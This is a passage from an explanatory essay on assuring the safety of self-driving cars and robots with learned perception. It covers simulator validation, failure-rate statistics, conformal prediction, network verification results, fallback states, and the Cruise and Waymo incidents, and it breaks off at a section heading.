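Liu and colleagues checked their simulated town by filling it with human drivers. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types was also close to real statistics.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it is at least partly a product of tuning. The simulated drivers crash because the program makes them briefly overlook a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers repeatedly adjusted how often each kind of human error occurs until the simulated mix of crashes matched real data. A simulator tuned this way could still be wrong about how human drivers react to a robotaxi that brakes unusually early.

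A better check is to predict something that wasn't used to tune the simulator. Researchers could tune it on one city and predict the crash rate in another, or predict a robotaxi fleet's crashes for the coming year. They could also run the same scenario on a track and in the simulator, then compare when the car brakes and how much room it leaves. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware around the Mcity test track among virtual traffic, and saw crashes similar to those in the simulation. That supports the simulator's model of how the car moves and decides, but they again bypassed the perception software.

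Simulated sensor data needs its own validation, because a simulated image that looks realistic to a person may be easier or harder for a network than a real photograph. Betschinske and colleagues say that current sensor models are not accurate enough to replace road tests entirely, and that small errors in such a model can greatly affect the result.

### After an update or a move to a new city

Strictly speaking, all of this evidence applies only to one version of the software under one set of conditions, so *n* goes back to zero if engineers retrain the detector.

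Some of the evidence from an old version still applies if there are grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the old version met its limit, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is at least as good, can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version meets the limit, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15 per cent. After five such updates without fresh evidence, this minimum falls to 45 per cent. Zhao and colleagues extended this reasoning to combine partial beliefs about the failure rates before and after a change with the results of driving since then. They advise against basing safety decisions on the trend in how often test drivers have to take over, even if takeovers have become steadily less frequent.

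Developers can also replay old recordings through the new software. This works better for a detector, which only has to recognize what was recorded, than for a planner, because the other cars in a recording can't react if the new planner brakes earlier. If the team keeps tuning the detector on the same recordings, a good score eventually shows little more than that the detector has learned them. New hardware is also a problem, since even moving a sensor on the car can change what it detects, as Betschinske and colleagues note.

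Evidence that a car meets its permitted failure rate can become invalid when the car moves to a new city, even if the car itself is unchanged. For example, suppose a detector is permitted to miss 4 pedestrians in a million, and it misses 1 in a million in clear weather and 1 in 10,000 in snow. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in snow, it misses about 2 in a million overall, which is half the permitted rate. In a city where 20 per cent of encounters happen in snow, it misses about 21 in a million, roughly five times the permitted rate. Engineers who had recorded the weather for each encounter could have predicted this before the move, provided that the old city had enough snow to measure the miss rate in snow.

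### Revising the estimate in service

Once the machine is in use, every hour adds data. The fleet from the earlier example, 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 100 hours a year, would meet about 100,000 pedestrians in their path each year. Nine months of driving without a failure would be enough to confirm the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵, but confirming 4 × 10⁻⁶ would take seven and a half years.

Disproving a claim is much faster. If the company had claimed a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the true rate were 4 × 10⁻⁵, the fleet would have about four failures in the first year. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more failures in that year would be less than 1 per cent. The company would therefore probably have to withdraw a badly wrong estimate within a year, although the failures would already have put people at risk.

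A gradual release limits that risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises work by Bishop and colleagues, who tie each stage of a release to the confidence gained so far. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a system that has run for *T* hours without a failure has a 90 per cent chance of running another *T*/9 hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. A cautious company would therefore add only about a ninth to its total operating hours before stopping to review.

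Measuring a failure rate depends on someone noticing the failures. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't record the miss, and if the pedestrian jumps clear, there may be no trace of it. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether braking was necessary, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, often with a simulator. In their hypothetical example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would show only the total of four failures. They found that even deliberately cautious calculations from such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

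Some researchers want to make the updating continuous. *CUBICS* (2026) describes turning counts of passes and failures into a level of confidence that engineers can lower if they find reason for doubt. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and detects lasting deviations from those predictions. It attributes the deviations to the data, the hardware or the model, and restricts the suspect component to keep it within a risk budget. They prove bounds on total risk and detection time under stated assumptions. But the program detects deviations, not injuries, so someone still has to establish how the two are related.

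*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes that machines assess the current situation and their own abilities while running. A car that detects dirt on its camera, for example, could slow down at once. This reduces the risk on that journey even if the long-run failure rate is unknown.

### What would settle the question

Counting failures across a large fleet can show whether a system meets a limit of around 1 failure in 25,000 encounters, as long as the software stays the same for long enough and someone checks for missed pedestrians. No foreseeable amount of driving would be enough to show that a learned component on its own meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The main disagreement is about limits between these two, where the result depends on redundancy, prior belief or simulation.

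The most useful evidence on redundancy would be a published count of how often camera, radar and lidar all miss the same pedestrian, broken down by weather, lighting and type of scene. If joint misses over several million encounters were about as rare as the product of the sensors' individual miss rates predicts, the hundredfold saving in the BMW example would be justified for those sensors. If joint misses were ten times more common than predicted, engineers would have to test the complete system.

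To check prior beliefs, assessors could record how confident they are that each release will meet its goals, and regulators could later count how many did. If nine in ten of the releases that assessors had been 90 per cent sure of met their goals, the assessors would have good reason to start the next calculation at 90 per cent.

A developer could test its simulator by running the real perception software in it and publishing a predicted crash rate for a new city before its first car drives there. After some tens of millions of miles, anyone could compare the prediction with the number of crashes. One correct prediction might be luck, but correct predictions for several cities would justify using simulation in place of some of the real-world driving.

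## Whether an envelope holds when perception is learned

A proof that a car obeying the stopping-distance formula can always stop in time requires no test mileage and covers the billionth hour of driving as well as the first. Supporters of safety envelopes can therefore claim something that no test fleet could show, but the proof applies only to a model. In the model, the monitor has the true distance to the obstacle, the brakes work as well as the engineers assumed, and the car can hurt people only by hitting them. Any of these assumptions can be false on a real road, and a distance estimated by a trained detector is almost always at least slightly wrong.

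These errors limit what even a perfect envelope can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of a machine's collisions involve obstacles its sensors missed, and the rest come from bad decisions about obstacles it detected. An envelope that relies on the same sensors can prevent only the collisions caused by bad decisions, so it can cut the total at most tenfold. In the robot-arm simulations by Wilkinson and colleagues, some of the remaining collisions were likewise caused by obstacles that the cameras did not capture.

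### Slippery roads and hard-braking drivers

The car in the earlier braking example is allowed to drive at 10.8 m/s with an obstacle 20 m ahead, because it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it travels 5.4 m before braking and needs another 29.2 m to stop, for a total of 34.6 m. It hits the obstacle at 27 km/h, even though the monitor applied its rule correctly and the proof contains no mistake.

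Engineers can design for the wet road, which lowers the limit to 8 m/s. The car then drives 26 per cent slower on dry days, unless it has information that the road is dry. On ice, which might give 1 m/s², the limit would be 5.8 m/s. There is always a worse surface, so engineers have to decide how rare a surface must be before they ignore it. This is a decision about acceptable risk, even though the proof contains no probabilities.

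Other drivers can also violate the model's assumptions. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, a gap of 15 m was enough if the front car never braked harder than 4 m/s². Suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind does the worst the formula permits, accelerating during its response time and then braking at only 4 m/s². They collide with a speed difference of about 42 km/h.

### Conformal prediction

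If engineers know that a detector never overestimates a distance by more than 2 m, they can subtract 2 m from every distance it reports. The car in the example must then be able to stop within 18 m instead of 20, which lowers its speed limit on the dry road from 10.8 to about 10.2 m/s. Sarah Dean and colleagues worked out the same kind of margin for barrier functions in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). Justifying the 2 m is the hard part, because nobody can derive a maximum error from the parameters of a large network.

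Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, takes the bound from recorded errors instead, as the planner by Lindemann and colleagues does for the movements of pedestrians. It works with any detector. For the braking car, engineers could proceed like this:

1. They collect 999 encounters that they did not use in training and for which they know the true distances, for example from a surveyed test track.
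2. For each encounter, they record the largest amount by which the detector overestimated the distance.
3. They sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They choose how often the bound may fail, say 1 per cent of encounters, and take the error in position (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990, which is the tenth largest. Suppose it is 2 m.
5. In service, the monitor subtracts 2 m from every reported distance.

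The fourth step holds because, if the next encounter is of the same kind as the 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the tenth-largest recorded error only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1 per cent.

The method can also account for pedestrians whom the detector misses, by counting each miss as an infinite error. If the detector missed ten or more of the 999 pedestrians, the tenth-largest error is infinite, so the car can't have a 1 per cent bound at any speed.

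A bound that may fail one per cent of the time exceeds the risk budget in the earlier example by a factor of 2,500, since that budget allowed the detector and brakes together to fail in one encounter out of 250,000. Not every failure injures someone. If the car is driving at its limit and the detector overestimates the distance by 2.5 m, half a metre more than the bound, the car hits the obstacle at 7 km/h. If the error is 6 m, it hits at 20 km/h. But conformal prediction limits only how often errors exceed the bound, not by how much, so engineers need separate evidence before they can count most failures as harmless.

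The engineers could instead choose a bound that fails in only one encounter out of 250,000. That takes at least 249,999 recorded encounters, and with that many, the bound is the largest error among them. But this failure rate is guaranteed only on average, over all the sets of recordings they might have collected. For the particular set they have, there is a 37 per cent chance that the bound fails more often than one time in 250,000. To be 95 per cent confident that it doesn't, they need about 750,000 encounters, the same number as under the rule of three. Conformal prediction lets engineers avoid assuming a shape for the error distribution, but they still need that many encounters.

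### When new encounters differ from the recorded ones

Exchangeability is the assumption that the next encounter is of the same kind as the recorded ones. Formally, every order of the recorded and new encounters must be equally probable. A system's first winter or a new camera breaks this assumption, and an attacker breaks it deliberately. Feng and colleagues describe how attackers can impair a lidar's obstacle detection with false signals, and an attacker will choose the moment when an error does the most damage.

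The envelope can break exchangeability too. If engineers record the errors with one controller and then add a filter that makes the car brake earlier, the camera records pedestrians from new distances and angles. *Perceive With Confidence* (Anushri Dixit and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for robots that move among stationary obstacles. It calibrates on whole rooms instead of single images and takes the worst error over the positions a robot might occupy in each room. New rooms must still resemble the recorded ones, but the robot may take a different path through them.

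Even when exchangeability holds, the 1 per cent failure rate is an average over all encounters. If 5 per cent of them happen at night and the bound fails in a fifth of those, failures at night account for the whole 1 per cent. The car would meet its guarantee and still be dangerous to pedestrians after dark. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but then they need enough recordings of each.

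A perception error can also lead to a wrong action later in the control loop. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. An envelope that took its list of obstacles from the same software would probably have allowed the manoeuvre.

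### The ACAS Xu networks

Engineers can try to prove that a network never makes certain errors, rather than measure the errors it makes. Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the memory.

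In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove or refute exact statements about these networks, such as that the network advises a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished.

A network can satisfy such statements and still let two aircraft collide, because each statement covers a single piece of advice, while the system gives new advice every second as both aircraft move. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore examined the network's successive advice together with the aircraft's motion. They started from near mid-air collisions, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards in one-second steps to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. To keep the number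 of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each command at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, it found near-collisions, including in the original system without rounding. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, it proved the rounded version safe. The result applies to networks based on an early prototype, so it isn't evidence that later versions are unsafe. It does show that proofs about a network's individual answers are a poor substitute for a proof that the aircraft is safe.

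Proofs about the whole loop still involve small networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for such proofs. The network in its cruise-control example has five layers of 20 neurons. The tools have to show that a car starting from a narrow range of positions and speeds keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to slow down. The network receives the distance and the speeds as numbers, so the example has no camera or detector.

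### The 2026 verification competition

Tools can handle much larger networks when the question is about a single answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on thousands of such questions. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 statements and refuting 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the questions in the main track. These are some of its results:

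| Network | Question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Does the answer stay the same if some or all pixels change slightly? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | The same, for every pixel | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Simplified object detector | Does at least one box still mark the object if the image changes slightly? | 66 | 0 | 6 |
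| Indoor object classifiers, 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Does the answer stay the same if the camera moves very slightly? | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image generator with distance estimator, 0.5 to 68 million parameters | Is the estimated distance close to the intended one? | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Formal methods are no longer generally intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, a limit Levy and Perl give as one of their reasons for using statistical tests. They are still right that the formal tools need access to the network's parameters, and the large networks in the table were checked only on narrow questions.

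Most of those questions are about local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. A proof for 200 photographs covers those 200 and their close neighbours, but not the picture that a car's camera will take tomorrow. It also doesn't show that the answer was right, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in a photograph can miss the same pedestrian under every permitted change. The permitted changes are usually tiny, far smaller than those caused by rain on the lens or a van half hiding a person. In the camera-movement test, the camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 10 m/s covers in a millionth of a second.

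The last row of the table comes closest to what an envelope requires. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The tool tries to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every distance in a small range and every setting of four other numbers that vary the scene. In 12 of the 21 cases, it found a picture for which the estimate was outside the permitted range. A proof in any of the other cases is useful only if the generated pictures resemble what a real camera would record, and nobody has proved that.

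Engineers also have to trust the tool. If a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on that input. If it reports a proof, they normally discover an error only when another tool finds a violation. On a set of image-recognition networks called vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winner reported 123. The designers of that set had already removed most pictures with an easily found violation, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

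The most practical use of these tools for envelopes may be checking small networks that describe the envelope itself. Engineers can train a network to act as a safety certificate, much like a barrier function, and then check whether it is valid in every state within stated limits. The winning tool settled all 12 such cases, with up to six state variables, and found half of the certificates invalid. The set deliberately includes networks from before their final round of training, so that share is not a good estimate of how often finished certificates are invalid. An invalid certificate gives no protection in the states where it is wrong, and these tools can detect the error before anyone relies on it.

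### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

If neither proofs nor recordings cover an input, the machine could at least detect that the input is unfamiliar and slow down. A monitor for this purpose scores every input by how much it differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Inputs that look ordinary to a person can be unfamiliar to a network. The National Academies committee describes racing drones whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track a little, human champions easily outperformed the drones. A useful monitor would have to raise an alarm at that small change but not at every shift in the light.

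An unfamiliarity score can be misleading. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained to estimate the probability of images of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those images. Some newer monitors look for signs of failure instead of unfamiliarity. In *SAFE* (2025), Qiao Gu and colleagues trained a detector on the internal signals of robot-control models during successful and failed attempts, then tested it on tasks it had not seen. This method requires examples of failure. Engineers can collect them by letting a robot drop cups, but they cannot let a car hit people to collect data.

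False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 1 in 1,000. That is 36 false alarms an hour. If the car meets an unfamiliar object once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real one. A car that slowed down for five seconds at each alarm would spend 5 per cent of its driving time doing so. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but then the monitor misses more unfamiliar objects.

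Conformal prediction can set the threshold to limit how often the monitor raises an alarm on familiar inputs, but it can't guarantee how often the monitor catches unfamiliar ones. That guarantee would require a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, including kinds nobody has thought of.

### Harm without a collision

Some hazards don't depend on distance or speed. Suppose a robot in a care home brings a patient the wrong bottle of medicine, a mistake that could kill the patient. The robot moves slowly, touches nobody and hands the bottle over gently. If the wrong bottle has the same size and weight as the right one, the barrier function has the same value for both, so the filter does not intervene.

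Feng and colleagues note that an instruction without a single harmful word can lead to a dangerous action, depending on what is in the room. They want robots to check plans against both physical limits and the meaning of the task. Engineers could add the rule "hand over only the prescribed medicine", but something then has to identify the medicine. If a trained classifier does this and is wrong once in 1,000 times, the rule fails at least that often. A barcode scanner is much better here because it doesn't have to recognise the bottle by sight, but scanning a barcode can't establish whether the person at the door is the patient or a confused visitor.

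### What caution costs

Each allowance for error makes the machine slower. With 2 m/s² of braking and a distance error of up to 2 m, the car's limit falls to 7.5 m/s. If it had to drive everywhere as though an obstacle might be 20 m ahead, it would take 133 seconds to travel a kilometre instead of 93, even on a dry, empty road.

In the results from Wilkinson and colleagues, the robot completed fewer tasks with their filter for the whole arm than with the older filter for the gripper, but almost as many without a collision. A fifth of the tasks it completed with the gripper filter involved a collision, compared with about one in 16 with the whole-arm filter. The main effect of the stricter whole-arm filter was that the robot left tasks unfinished when it would otherwise have knocked something over. That tradeoff is worth making when the robot works beside a person, but not in an empty warehouse.

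Networks that are easier to prove things about also tend to be less accurate, and accuracy matters more than proof for a car that has to brake for pedestrians. The competition used classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to withstand small changes in the image. One design recognised 83.5 per cent of pictures when he trained it to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, but only 57.2 per cent when he trained it for changes of up to 8 levels. The share of pictures with both a correct answer and a proof that the answer is stable fell from 66.0 to 35.5 per cent.

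### The advocates' replies

People who favour envelopes accept that their assumptions can fail, but answer that the assumptions are few and written down, so engineers can test each one and give it a share of the risk budget. This is an advantage over a network whose assumptions nobody can list. The calculation is the same as in the first view. The probability that the car leaves the envelope is at most the sum of the probabilities that the distance bound fails, that the road is too slippery, that another driver breaks the rules, and that the safety layer malfunctions.

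They would also take the distance from several kinds of sensor. Radar and lidar measure it physically, and a monitor can use the shortest distance that any of the sensors reports. The car is then in danger only if all of them overestimate, although shared causes make this more likely than it would be if their errors were independent. Using the shortest distance also makes the car brake needlessly more often. If each of three sensors reports a phantom obstacle once in 100 hours, the car brakes for a phantom about three times as often as with one sensor. Radar and lidar also need software to decide which echoes matter, and in many cars that software is learned too.

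Another reply is to check the assumptions while the machine runs. A car can measure its deceleration whenever it brakes, and lower its speed limit if the road allows less than expected. But gentle braking at 1 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least 1 m/s², which justifies a speed of 5.8 m/s in the example. To confirm 4 m/s², the car has to brake that hard. Rain sensors and reports from other cars help, and the cautious rule is to assume the road is wet until there is evidence that it is dry.

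The machine can check a bound on perception errors in a similar way. A car's measurements usually improve as it approaches an obstacle, so it can compare its earlier estimate with the later one. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès widen the bound after each failure and narrow it slightly after each success. In the long run, the share of failures approaches the chosen rate even if exchangeability doesn't hold. This works for frequent, mostly harmless errors, but the correction comes too late for a failure that may happen once in 250,000 encounters and can kill someone. The car also has no later measurement to compare if it never detects the obstacle.

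The most convincing reply is to narrow the operational design domain. A warehouse truck that drives at 2 m/s, with the same reaction time of 0.5 s and brakes that slow it at 2 m/s², stops within 2 m. If the floor is twice as slippery as the engineers assumed, it needs 3 m. The same kind of mistake added almost 15 m to the stopping distance of the car on the road, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The truck's designers can cover the error with one extra metre, and a laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle without any training data.

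## Whether there is always a safe state to fall back to

The warehouse truck is easy to make safe because it can stop almost anywhere. A truck stopped in an aisle delays the next one but hurts nobody, so its designers can let it stop whenever there is any doubt about safety. Safety envelopes depend on having a safe state like this, because the backup controller has to bring the machine to one. Risk budgets also depend on it when engineers count a failure as harmless because the machine detected it. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in the path of everyone behind it, and an aircraft can't stop in the air.

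### The steps of a fallback

A fallback begins when the machine detects that it can't carry on normally. *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a self-driving car might have to break off a journey. It sorts them into failures within the operational design domain (a dead sensor, a lost radio connection, sudden ice), arrival at the edge of that domain, and events the designers didn't expect. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but nobody has written a check for an unexpected event, so the car may keep driving. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), the standard for fallback manoeuvres, classifies ways of stopping and sets tests for the two simplest, but it doesn't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop.

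After a failure, a machine may continue with reduced function, hand over to a person, or stop, depending on what its design allows. A fail-safe machine goes to a harmless state, usually by switching off. A fail-degraded machine carries on with reduced function, for example at half speed after losing one of its sensors. A fail-operational machine keeps its full function because a second system takes over.

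Cars mix these designs, because even stopping takes working equipment. If the main computer fails at 100 km/h, the car still has to sense the road, steer and brake for perhaps ten seconds to reach a clear hard shoulder. It therefore needs a second computer and a second power supply that last at least that long. But duplicates of the same design may share a weakness. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear power stations, where operators couldn't reach extremely low failure rates just by adding emergency generators and had to install generators of different designs.

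In the last step, someone or something has to get the machine out of the state it stopped in. Rules and standards cover this step the least.

### Minimal risk and mitigated risk

A minimal risk condition is the stable, usually stopped, state that a fallback is meant to reach. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines it as a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. This state is not necessarily safe, because the least bad option qualifies even when every option is bad.

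The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the state that a particular system can attain from the state that people can reasonably expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. In its example, a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a path to the hard shoulder. Stopping in its lane may now be the best the car can do, but the steering, brakes and road are all fine, and a car with spare sensors would have reached the shoulder. The driving system has therefore failed, even if it reached the best state available to it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, however, the two states are the same.

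Without that distinction, a maker could avoid the problem by choosing a loose definition. Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that means whatever state the system is able to reach, then any car that reliably stops in its lane is Level 4, and a worse design has a lower standard to meet.

The UN drafting group chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solutions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). Regulation No. 185 now uses the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", but gives no reason. A plausible reason is that "minimal" suggests no lower risk was possible, while "mitigated"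 means only that the car has reduced the risk.

The new term doesn't settle the deer example. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should end up stopped with its parking brake on, but it may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in a parking space. SAE, the engineering body behind J3016, proposed that all cars under the regulation should aim for a safe location. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also noted that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report stops in unsafe places or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. If that doesn't change, incident reports will omit some of the data engineers need to work out how dangerous their fallback is.

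### A fallback uses up part of the budget

The car in the pedestrian example may cause 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour from all hazards together. Suppose it breaks off its journey and stops in traffic once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 seriously injures someone. The fallback then adds

*10⁻³ stops per hour × 10⁻⁴ serious injuries per stop = 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour*

That risk alone uses up the whole limit, so even a car that detected every pedestrian perfectly would have no allowance left for any other hazard. If the engineers give the fallback a tenth of the limit, the car is allowed to stop only once in 10,000 hours, unless they can make each stop less dangerous.

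*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar and others, 2021, summarised by Kröger and Brettin) lists three quantities to consider: how often the car stops, how risky its position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. In the example, the risk of 10⁻⁴ might consist of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the manoeuvre and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for each of the ten minutes the car stands in the lane. A recovery crew arriving after five minutes would cut the total to 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the car reached a shoulder where standing is a tenth as dangerous, the total would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ even with a ten-minute wait. BSI Flex 1888, a guide from the British standards body, similarly treats the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final condition as one event, and calls for the overall risk to be as low as possible.

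This arithmetic also applies to how sensitive a monitor should be, because a false alarm that stops the car puts people at risk. In an invented example, a real danger arises once in 10,000 hours, one missed danger in 100 seriously injures someone, and each stop still carries a risk of 10⁻⁴.

| Monitor setting | Needless stops | Dangers missed | Serious injuries per hour, from missed dangers and all stops |
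|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 1 in 100,000 hours | 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Medium | 1 in 5,000 hours | 4% | 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| High sensitivity | 1 in 500 hours | 1% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The most sensitive monitor setting does slightly worse than the least sensitive one, because its needless stops hurt more people than it saves. If stopping were ten times safer, the most sensitive setting would be the best of the three, at about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Engineers therefore can't choose the threshold of a monitor for unfamiliar inputs until they know how dangerous it is for the car to stop.

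### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The robotaxi mentioned earlier, which dragged a pedestrian after a perception error, belonged to Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then pulled over to get out of traffic while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

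The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to that analysis, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is usually the better fallback because it clears the lane. With someone under the car, the only acceptable response was to stay put. The car could have done so, but it pulled over because the selection of a fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. A rule that cars must always leave the traffic lane would have led to the same injury.

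Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such a case. In its recall documents, it estimated that without the change a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, that is once every 500,000 to 5 million hours, or between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Even the lower rate is twice the limit for all hazards in the pedestrian example, though the rate of actual serious injuries would be lower because not every such collision would cause one. Cruise's driverless fleet had covered only a few million miles, so its testing could easily have missed a hazard this rare.

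### Handing over to the driver

In a Level 3 car, such as one with BMW's traffic-jam system, the fallback is the person in the driving seat. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of such handovers in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Most of these studies used a simulator and gave drivers an urgent reason to react. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over without time pressure, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

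The average takeover time is the wrong figure for a risk budget because the danger comes from the slowest drivers. Drivers also need time to regain control after they take hold of the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself, which gives a slow driver time to respond. At 60 km/h it covers 167 m in that time, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 35 m, so it must travel about 200 m with whatever problem made it ask for help. If the failure is severe, it may begin to stop immediately. The newer rules also require a car that relies on a human to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The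 UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary.

Even trained operators can fail when a machine hands them control. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a degraded mode without the usual protection against stalling. French investigators found that the aircraft was still flyable, but the crew put it into a stall and never recovered. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the handover. The crew had been given control when the aircraft's information was least reliable, and they needed that information to understand what was happening.

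### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis have no driver to hand over to, so companies employ people in control rooms. These staff respond to queries from the car or approve a manoeuvre it has planned, but they generally don't steer it.

Little is known about how often remote staff intervene. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies. The next month he told the road-safety regulator NHTSA in a letter that all of them had refused to disclose this figure. Markey (2026) also found that the companies differed widely in where their staff work, what qualifications they need and how much connection delay the companies permit. He accepts that remote staff can make the cars safer. But without knowing how often staff intervene, outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet's good record is due to the software. Cruise had been more open in 2023, when its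 chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

A single event can also make a whole fleet need its control room at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said in a blog post that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, instructed the cars to pull over, and said it would change the software so that they could act more decisively in a power cut.

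A rough model shows how quickly a power cut can overwhelm the people who answer the cars' requests for help. Normally, 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That keeps eight or nine people busy on average, so a team of 15 copes easily. In a power cut, each car asks after every three minutes of driving. The team can still answer only 1,800 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about once every 33 minutes and stands still for roughly 30 of those minutes. To keep the fleet moving at its usual pace, the company would need well over 100 people.

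Requesting confirmation was a cautious choice that worked well while dark traffic signals were rare. The cars then failed together from a common cause, as redundant sensors can. A risk budget that multiplies the average rate of stops by the average risk per stop doesn't account for this, because a hundred cars stopping at once can close a district, while the same stops spread over a year would go unnoticed.

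Groups of robotaxis have also stopped in the road without a power cut. About 20 Cruise cars blocked a San Francisco street for hours in June 2022, and around a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan at the end of March 2026, which local police attributed to a system fault. Kröger and Brettin deal only with private cars, but they note that a hard shoulder may not have room for several stranded vehicles from a fleet.

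### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

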